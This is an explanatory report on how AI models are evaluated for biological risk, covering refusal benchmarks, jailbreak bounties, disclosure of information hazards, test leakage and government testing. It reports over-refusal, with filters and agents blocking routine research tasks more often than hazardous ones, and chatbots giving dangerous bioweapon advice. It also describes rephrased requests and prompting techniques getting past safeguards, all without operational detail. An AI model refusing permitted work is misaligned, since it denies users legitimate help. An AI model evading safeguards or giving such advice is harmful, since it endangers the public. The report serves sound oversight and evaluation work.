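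*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), the LatchBio benchmark that xAI cited for Grok 4.6, tested AI agents on longer research tasks. It has 46 tasks that conceal a hazard and 61 routine ones based on published research. The researchers ran each of 16 combinations of models and agent software three times on every task.

| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A direct question | A research task, usually with data files |
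| What it has to recognise | A dangerous request | A hazard hidden in the data |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | 5.6% to 96.4% | 1% to 62% |
| Refusals of harmless or routine requests | Under 2% for most models, but nearly 24% for the strictest | 7% to 74% |
| Strictest models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recent versions of Claude Opus | Claude Opus |
| What it doesn't measure | Whether an answer is accurate or useful, or whether the model holds out over a longer conversation | Whether the completed work would help an attacker |

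Claude models refuse the most across the benchmarks, but the results differ on how well the refusals separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. On BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and answered 76.3% of the harmless ones, and most of its mistakes on harmless prompts involved borderline subjects. On BioSecBench-Refusal, nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which is worse than refusing at random.

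Alarming words probably explain much of this. The routine tasks often contained terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid them. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from filters outside the model, which blocked the request before the agent could examine the data. For GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. When the researchers instead asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. This is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the filters left few attempts to study.

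The routine tasks also have no correct refusal rate. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that a public chatbot should probably be stricter than a service for verified scientists. A developer can choose the benchmark that makes its policy look good. A strict company can cite BioTIER's score for refusing dangerous prompts, and a permissive one can cite a score that also rewards routine work.

BioTIER found something that a test before release could not have. The researchers retested four models on 2 July, only weeks after the first tests, using the same prompts and grading.

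| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The models' behaviour changed under the same names. Gemini's improvement came with a large increase in blocking by Google's filters, and it still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. A model report describes the safeguards at one point in time, so it could be out of date within weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 66% may also have changed since it was measured. SecureBio's public refusal tracker is meant to catch such changes. It also comes close to one of the two scores in the forum proposal for a report card, which rates how well safeguards block dangerous requests, but it doesn't measure a model's ability without safeguards.

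BioTIER also shows that one company can achieve little alone. The least restrictive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, so they may have been wrong. But a stricter company's refusals offer limited protection if an equally capable model will answer. AI firms and philanthropic funders helped pay for BioTIER's development. According to Marshall and colleagues, the funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the paper.

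### OpenAI's biology bug bounty

OpenAI pays outsiders to test whether its safeguards withstand persistent attempts to bypass them. Its bounties reward a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a private set on biological safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires the prompt to work in a new conversation without triggering moderation.

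| Round | Challenge | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5, from August 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Five questions on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| Permanent programme, from July 2026 | OpenAI's biosafety challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion.

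For the bounty, OpenAI invites specialists it has already vetted and considers applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. Successful applicants sign a confidentiality agreement. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, the agreement covered every prompt, response, finding and message. Secrecy makes sense because a working jailbreak could help an attacker until OpenAI fixes the problem. The arrangement also gives researchers permission to do what the terms of use would normally forbid. But OpenAI chooses the model, the questions and the entrants, and judges whether anyone has won.

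OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), which announced the permanent programme, doesn't say whether anyone had won an earlier round, how many people took part, or what OpenAI changed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because somebody had and it wanted to find more weaknesses.

Even an unclaimed prize would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people seriously tried to win it. If 100 equally skilled people tried independently and all failed, the chance that the next one would succeed could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If only ten had tried, it could be as high as 26%. An attacker also may not need a universal jailbreak, since one useful answer could be enough. OpenAI could publish the number of entrants, the hours they spent, the number of full and partial successes, and whether it had fixed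 each weakness, without revealing any prompts.

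## Which findings should be published, and which withheld?

Anyone who reports on a biological risk evaluation has to distinguish, for each part of it, details that could help an attacker from facts that readers need to judge the result. The number of people who entered OpenAI's bug bounty, for example, could not help an attacker the way a working jailbreak could.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types he described matter most here:

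- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something important, even if it is already public. An attacker has many possible approaches to choose from, and a warning about one of them narrows the search.

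The definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a chatbot's confident but mistaken advice doesn't qualify. But an expert has to read the advice to find out whether it is mistaken, and until then an evaluator has to treat it as potentially dangerous.

### Which parts of an evaluation are sensitive

| Part of the evaluation | How it could help an attacker | What readers lose if it stays private |
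|---|---|---|
| Test questions | They show which problems specialists consider important | The chance to judge whether the test measures the danger |
| Correct answers | They may solve a practical problem outright | The chance to find mistakes in the answer key |
| Model transcripts | They can contain a dangerous answer and the prompts that produced it | The best evidence of whether the graders scored the model properly |
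| Ways safeguards failed | Anyone can copy a working method until the developer fixes the weakness | Evidence that the failure was real and that the fix worked |
| List of abilities tested | It draws attention to what specialists fear | Knowledge of what the evaluators left out |
| Headline score | It may show which model is the most capable or the least restrictive | Any way to compare the model with a threshold or with its rivals |

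Evaluators can usually publish the list of abilities they test for if it is general. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, starts from categories of risky research that biologists and governments have discussed openly for years, and gives examples of matching AI abilities. An evaluator who names the same broad categories tells an attacker little that is new. Announcing that a particular model had just become the first to master a particular step would be riskier.

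Headline scores are also mostly safe to publish. If models are ranked by how often they refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can see which one to try first, but they could learn much the same by trying several chatbots in an afternoon. Publishing a low score gives the developer a reason to improve.

Transcripts and answers need more care, and their danger depends on what an attacker already has. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a harmful project to a puzzle and argue that the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish. Suppose a project needs several pieces of knowledge, and an attacker would find piece *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. If the pieces are independent, the chance of finding all *n* of them is:

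*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Publishing piece *i* makes it certain that the attacker has it, which multiplies the overall chance by 1/*q*ᵢ. With four pieces that the attacker would find with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 5%, the chance of finding them all is 1.8%. Publishing the easiest piece raises it to 2%, and publishing the hardest raises it to 36%. (This is the chance of having the knowledge, which is still a long way from carrying out an attack.)

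Attackers differ in how likely they are to discover a withheld finding on their own. A state laboratory would probably rediscover one that is easy to work out, so publishing it would help that laboratory little. Lewis and colleagues point out that many unsophisticated attackers might never discover the same finding, so it can be risky to publish even something that an expert considers obvious.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

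Biologists publicly disputed these questions over H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between humans. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use as a substitute for humans. In autumn 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers before publication.

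The board first recommended publishing the papers without some of the details. It wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then, but feared that the full papers would let others make such a virus. Its advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, agreed, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

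In March 2012 the board changed its mind, after the researchers had presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It also thought the data could improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation against pandemics. The minority concluded from Fouchier's paper that the viruses did appear to combine the two properties. It also doubted that laboratory mutations would match those in nature,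 or that existing monitoring could make much use of them soon.

Some of the early alarm may have come from unclear writing. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that *Science* said it would make sure the revised paper clearly stated that the virus had killed none of the ferrets that caught it from one another through the air. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the board now better understood the work's public health value.

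The law had also made redaction impractical. The board's original plan could work only if vaccine researchers and health officials received the missing details privately. But CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons would have triggered export control laws, which would have made it impossible to share the details even with people who needed them. That left the board to choose between publishing the details and sharing them with almost nobody. One board member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation. The board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them, and the minority agreed.

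It was also unclear who had the final say. The board could only advise, and the funder, two journals and the authors all had some control. The World Health Organization had already favoured full publication, while the Dutch government was investigating whether it could use export controls to stop Fouchier's paper. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta before the board's first recommendation. The board based its second decision partly on unpublished data on the virus and a classified briefing, so outsiders could not fully check its reasons for supporting publication. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers later in 2012.

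An evaluator who finds something alarming in an AI model could face the same problem, with a report too sensitive to publish and no agreed way to send it to the people who could act on it. The board advised identifying such risks early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript.

### How secrecy can fail

Lewis and colleagues later argued that openness and secrecy can both backfire, so disclosure should not be treated as a single scale running from one to the other. In a 2013 case they describe, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. This limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment and delayed the correction of an error. When other laboratories finally received samples, they found that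 the toxin was less unusual than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked.

A similar thing could happen with an AI evaluation. If evaluators report that a model has given dangerously good advice but don't show anyone the transcript, a misreading could go uncorrected for years. They could equally misjudge dangerous advice as harmless.

In 2001, by contrast, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published their discovery that a modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, critics thought the finding could only endanger the public. The Australian government considered publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise have made a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the risk. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think the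 case for secrecy was stronger here than for the toxin, because the worst outcome was a global catastrophe and the finding was a larger part of what someone would need to know to cause harm.

Public arguments about secrecy create their own risks. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Even a general warning can have this effect. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

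The main recommendation is to release information in the way that most disadvantages malicious people relative to everyone else. This requires researchers to anticipate hazards before they begin and to consider how much each group would gain from the information. The best choice is often between full publication and silence, such as vetting who receives the details, or publishing a discovery without highlighting how someone could misuse it.

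*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, turns this advice into a procedure. Researchers assess the hazard when they propose a project, before its midpoint, and at the end. They rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two ratings into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Most projects can proceed without restriction. Others may have to withhold methods or data, and a few may have to stop. The organisation's leaders and an independent review body check the researchers' judgements.

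The ratings are still matters of opinion, but a written procedure lets a reviewer see whether a disagreement is about how likely misuse is or how bad it would be. The first assessment also happens before there are any results that someone might want to defend or hide. The working paper acknowledges that the approach relies heavily on self-regulation. Outside help is also scarce. The paper cites researchers who say that the US advisory board was meant to help with difficult cases but rarely did so, and stopped offering this help after the H5N1 dispute.

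### The rules evaluators follow now

AI evaluators write most of their own rules. SecureBio withholds biological information that a model should refuse to provide under BioTIER, its refusal benchmark. It may also consult academics, civil society groups and governments. Consultation is necessary because a method of getting past a filter might contain no biology, and so wouldn't resemble anything in BioTIER.

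Developers can't remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but a second reviewer who had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions could. SecureBio also withholds protected intellectual property, which it does to protect the owner rather than the public. A report would be easier to trust if it labelled these redactions separately from those made to protect the public.

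The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, supports openness by default. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends "selective disclosure" for material that could enable misuse or spoil a test. An evaluator who can't release a dangerous set of questions should explain how specialists wrote and checked it, and perhaps provide invented examples. The essay also divides readers into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who must fix any weakness. Evaluators can share jailbreak methods with only the last two groups, under secure conditions.

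The essay belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is more technical and advises evaluators on how to run existing software-graded tests.

| | SecureBio's rules | Canadian essay | International network's guidance |
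|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | SecureBio's own assessments | AI evaluations in general | Automated tests of AI models |
| Reasons to withhold | Biological hazard, intellectual property, protection of its tests | Misuse, safety, protection of tests | Protection of tests |
| What to do about safeguard failures | Withhold the details if they are hazardous | Tell the developer and trusted bodies, and give the public a general description | Record the methods and their effects |
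| What readers get instead of sensitive details | Summary scores, and a statement on whether redactions matter | An account of how the test was built, and possibly invented examples | Mostly outside its scope |

The network's guidance and the Canadian essay are reasonably compatible. Evaluators should keep complete logs, including which safeguards were on and how they tried to bypass them, and then decide who may see each part. But the network's guidance excludes safeguard testing, agentic tasks, expert assessment, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. For these parts of a biological evaluation, where disclosure decisions are hardest, evaluators have only the essay's general principles to follow.

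A summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the essay "a case for maximum transparency". That is too strong for biology, where the essay's exceptions could cover most of the questions, answers and transcripts. The essay also doesn't specify who should settle the disagreement when a developer calls a passage dangerous and the evaluator thinks it is only embarrassing. Under its own rules, SecureBio keeps control of the report.

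The case for withholding a finding can also weaken or strengthen after a report comes out. A jailbreak is much less useful once the developer has fixed the weakness, while a laboratory detail may become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that governments keep monitoring the changing factors behind their decisions to share information with the international network. Evaluators could similarly set a date to review each redaction.

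### Keeping test questions out of training data

Another reason evaluators keep questions secret is that a published test can end up in the next model's training data. ISED warns that developers could also use released questions to generate similar ones for training, which would be harder to detect.

Suppose a model would get a fraction *a* of the questions right without any leak, and it has memorised the answers to a fraction *c* of them. If the leaked questions are as difficult as the others, it will score:

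*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

A model that deserved 50% would score 60% if a fifth of the test had leaked.

If a model has trained on the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, it looks more capable than it is. The developer may then adopt safeguards it doesn't need, or may dismiss a genuinely alarming score as memorisation. The mistake is more dangerous in a test of refusals, because the model may learn to refuse the exact prompts it trained on and still answer similar requests, which makes it look safer than it is.

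Comparing a model's scores on a holdout set and on the other questions can reveal a leak, but a small holdout set can miss large leaks. Suppose a model would score 60% on a 300-question test without a leak. If the evaluator holds back 60 questions chosen at random, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the two parts. By the formula above, about 35% of the other 240 questions would have to leak to produce a gap that large. If the evaluator holds back half of the test, chance could explain a gap of up to about 11 points, which corresponds to a leak of about 28%. This supports ISED's argument that evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

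Evaluators can also add a unique marker, called a canary string, to test files so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. If a model can reproduce the marker, its developer probably trained it on the file. The method fails if the developer doesn't search for the marker, or if someone copies the questions to another website without it. Even if leaked answers never reach the training data, a model with internet access may look them up during the test and spoil it. The network's guidance suggests turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it.

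Evaluators can also spoil a test themselves by adjusting their prompts until a model does well on particular questions, which makes its score on those questions too high. The network suggests experimenting on a handful of questions, using 70–80% of the test to refine the prompts, and saving the other 20–30% for the final score. On a test with 322 questions, like SecureBio's virology test, this would leave 64 to 97 for the final score. With 64 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the full test. The network offers these shares as a starting point, and a biological evaluator with few questions would probably need a different split.

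This secrecy makes results harder to replicate. Other scientists can't rerun a private test, and they may never discover mistakes in its answer key. One remedy is to let an independent body hold a copy and run it for them, a role that ISED considers well suited to members of the network. Another is to publish questions once evaluators stop using them. Leakage is then no longer a reason to withhold them, so only questions that are dangerous in themselves need to stay private. For this to work, evaluators would have to record why they withheld each question.

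### When secrecy protects the company

Bostrom wrote that policies to restrict information "have often served special interests". A developer may be right that a test is too dangerous to show anyone, but it would also have a reason to say so if the test were badly designed, and some details are both dangerous to release and embarrassing to the developer.

In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that biosecurity experts had received alarming answers from chatbots. *La Nación* published a Spanish version, *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*. An AI company had hired one of the experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a chatbot before its release. He said the chatbot gave him detailed advice about a biological attack, including answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen or print some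 other details, in case they inspired someone. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. According to Relman, the company added some safeguards after his tests, but not enough.

Leaving out the pathogen protected the public at little loss to readers, but leaving out the company's name mainly protected the company. If the weakness remained, withholding the name might have had some security value, since naming the company could have directed attackers to a vulnerable product. But customers, rival experts and politicians could not ask the company what it had fixed without knowing which company it was.

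Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. They also acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards. Experts in the report agreed that an attack would still require considerable expertise.

The first part of the reply is weaker than it sounds. A chatbot can create an attention hazard without revealing anything new, by selecting the few useful facts from thousands of papers and putting them in order. In the puzzle calculation, publishing an already public fact is harmless only if the attacker would have found it anyway. The second part could be true, but neither the experts' impressions nor the companies' assurances can settle it. Independent biologists could read the full transcripts, compare them with what a person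 finds in the same time using a search engine, and publish a verdict while keeping the transcripts private.

The newspaper could do only part of this. It saw more than a dozen conversations, and other researchers confirmed some of the answers that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had collected. That makes the report much stronger than an anonymous claim. But the experts chose which conversations to share, so readers can't tell how often chatbots give such answers or how many attempts they took. Publishing those two numbers would have informed readers without helping an attacker.

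Developers also choose which of their own findings to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The public knows more as a result, but a company that publishes by choice can also leave out the cases that reflect badly on its safeguards.

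### One finding, four audiences

Suppose a fictional nonprofit, Fenmoor, tests Heron 3, a model from the fictional developer Larkfield. Fenmoor sends it 400 requests that specialists think a model should refuse. Larkfield's filter blocks 92% of them. When Fenmoor presents the same requests differently, the filter blocks only 61%, and Heron 3 answers the other 156. Two biologists judge that 15 of those answers could help a trained scientist do something dangerous.

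Larkfield receives the full finding first, because only Larkfield can fix the filter. Fenmoor then has four other audiences to consider.

| Audience | What Fenmoor shares | What it holds back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The model version, dates, scores, margins of error, and whether Larkfield has fixed the problem | The requests, the way Fenmoor presented them, and the answers | Readers can judge the safeguard but can't copy the method |
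| Vetted researchers | The public report, the grading instructions, harmless requests that expose the same weakness, and supervised access to redacted transcripts | The 15 dangerous answers | They can check the grading and repeat the experiment |
| Other developers | A description of the weakness, and the harmless requests | The dangerous material and Larkfield's trade secrets | Their own filters may fail in the same way |
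| Governments | The full report, including the 15 answers and the biologists' reasoning | Trade secrets that don't affect the finding | They can assess the threat using intelligence that Fenmoor doesn't have |

The public version might read:

> In May we tested the released version of Heron 3 with 400 requests that biosecurity specialists think a model should refuse. Larkfield's filter blocked 92% of them (95% confidence interval 89–95%). When we presented the same requests differently, it blocked 61% (56–66%). Two biologists read the 156 answers that got through this second time and judged that 15 could help a trained scientist cause harm. They compared each of the 15 with what they could find online in an hour, and thought four went meaningfully further. We told Larkfield on 15 May, and it changed the filter. When we tested it again on 20 June, the filter blocked 90% of the altered requests.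 We have withheld the requests, our method and the answers because they could help someone misuse this model or another one. At Larkfield's request, we also removed one commercial detail about the filter. Two outside specialists have read the full report and agree that neither omission changes our conclusions. We paid for this work ourselves, and Larkfield had no power to approve or block this statement.

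A reader can tell from this that the filter had a serious weakness, that the repair mostly worked, and that only a few answers were dangerous. The reader could also tell that Larkfield was wrong if it called the test harmless, or that Fenmoor was exaggerating if it described all 156 failures as recipes.

Fenmoor keeps the 15 answers within a small group because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with five recipients and about 39% with 50. The researchers in the second group can check whether the filter failed without seeing the answers, so sharing the answers with them would add risk for little benefit.

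Fenmoor also has to arrange these channels before it starts testing. It needs legal advice on export controls, a secure way to contact the government, and agreements with the researchers and the other developers. Without these, it could end up like the US advisory board in 2012, which had no lawful way to send the details to the people who needed them.

The last decision is when to publish. Fenmoor could give Larkfield a fixed period to repair the filter first, as software security researchers often do. If Larkfield missed the deadline, Fenmoor could still publish the scores and say that the weakness remained, without describing how to exploit it. Publishing would alert some attackers, but an open-ended delay would let Larkfield keep the finding secret by not fixing the filter. If Heron 3 were an open-weight model, a repair could not reach copies already downloaded. Fenmoor would then have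 to keep its method private for much longer, but it would have little reason to delay the scores, because waiting would not make those copies safer.

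## What do governments test, and what do laws require?

Governments can test models themselves and require developers to accept outside review. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

A government evaluator may know things that a private group such as SecureBio can't. Intelligence agencies follow groups that have sought biological weapons, and may know which obstacles stopped them. An evaluator with that information can check whether a model would help someone overcome those obstacles. Governments also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and officials may have legal powers to act on an alarming finding.

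Government testing also has disadvantages. Outside biologists can't check a conclusion that rests on classified evidence. Officials may want a favourable result for a company they see as a national asset, or an unfavourable one for a company they dislike. Government testers usually need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model, which gives companies some of the same power over them as over private evaluators.

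### What CAISI and UK AISI have disclosed

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 for biological risk before its release in April 2026, and OpenAI described the work in two short paragraphs of its system card. CAISI received a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and another with reduced refusals. CAISI and other parts of the US government examined whether the models could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in this ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

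That comparison covers about eight months of progress, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it is a harder test than OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5 as High in biology, so a model could match it and still be dangerous. The word "broad" also does not rule out a large gain in one narrow area.

SecureBio recorded its highest virology score yet on GPT-5.5 in the same month. The two results don't conflict, because SecureBio's is a score on a fixed set of questions and CAISI's is a judgement about a range of scenarios. CAISI was probably better placed to judge the model's underlying ability, since it had a version that refused less. But the public can learn far more from SecureBio's report. OpenAI's summary of CAISI's work doesn't give the number of experts or scenarios, or any measure of the model's performance. Some of that may be classified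 for good reason, but probably not the number of experts.

Government testers have published more in the past. In late 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and UK AISI released joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that included biological tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task with AI as with the internet alone. It also found that expert testers took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

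The British figures help readers follow the field as a whole, but not check a company's judgement about a particular model. The only UK AISI tests reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 are of cyber abilities and cyber safeguards, so readers can't assume that the institute tested for biological risks just because a model report names it.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more. The lab will be an independent nonprofit. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, its first two tasks will be to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

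The announcement doesn't mention testing developers' models. Hindustan Times describes the lab's second objective as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which goes further than the government's text. For now the lab mainly uses AI models, but its research is supposed to improve resilience to AI-enabled risks, so it may eventually produce findings relevant to evaluations.

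The companies' share is in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab can't pay virologists with model credits, and a credit probably costs the company less than its listed price. But if both provide the full amount, they will account for two-thirds of the lab's announced resources.

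This would be a poor arrangement for an evaluator, because the lab will depend on the companies' cooperation. Google DeepMind is joining as a research partner and also expects to provide access to its models. This conflict of interest matters less while the lab works on vaccines, but it would matter a great deal if ministers began citing the lab as an independent check on the companies that supply it.

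Britain already has a separate body for that job, UK AISI. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that the same announcement included an extra £120 million for the institute. (The article gives the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion matches pounds.) The money should make the institute less dependent on free computing from developers, but it doesn't give the institute a right to see their unreleased models.

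### Why customers lost access to Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could get a model off the market within hours. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

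Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, said the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The concern was about cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government regarded this as a way to get past the guardrails and reach Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic disagreed. It tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

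Biology does not appear as a reason in any of these accounts. The letter was so vague that outsiders cannot completely rule out an unstated concern. But the fix Anthropic made before the government lifted the controls was also about cybersecurity. It was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

Fable 5's filters were so strict at launch that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic explained then that the model "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks". Anthropic was therefore treating Fable 5 as a biological risk, but that risk was not why customers lost access to the model.

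The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

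Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. That should cover a model with unusual biological abilities. But the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic doesn't say how large an advance counts as material.

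### A strong power without a settled procedure

The order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It meant the government could make a company stop selling a model even without a licensing system. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The executive order also expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

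LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks. But Anthropic complained that this decision had not followed principles of fair and fact-based regulation, and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

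An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic made the June order harder to trust. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a supply chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that the order was retaliation, and LBC reported that the dispute had been easing. Suspicion of retaliation would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published a standard and explained its decision in writing.

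CAISI's part in the episode had the same weakness. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought well of safeguards that another part of the same department had found worrying enough to justify an emergency order. CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, and it may have measured something different, but readers can't check either possibility without its report.

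Gold reports that the White House also intervened before the release of GPT-5.6, asking OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. In *Five Things*, the biosecurity blogger mattsbiodefense (2026) complained of a government body making enforceable decisions case by case and mostly on its own.

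SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that improvising like this would be more dangerous with biology. Anthropic could repeat the cyber demonstration on other models within two weeks. Finding out whether a model's laboratory advice works would take longer, because someone may have to spend weeks carrying it out. The government would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and leaving a possibly dangerous model on sale.

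### Auditing a company and testing its model

A law can require an auditor to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, or it can require outside specialists to test what the model can do in biology. A company could pass the audit by running the tests its procedures call for, even if virologists wouldn't trust those tests. News reports that no law requires third-party evaluation of AI models are referring to testing by outside specialists, not to audits.

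The main rules already on the books differ a good deal:

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
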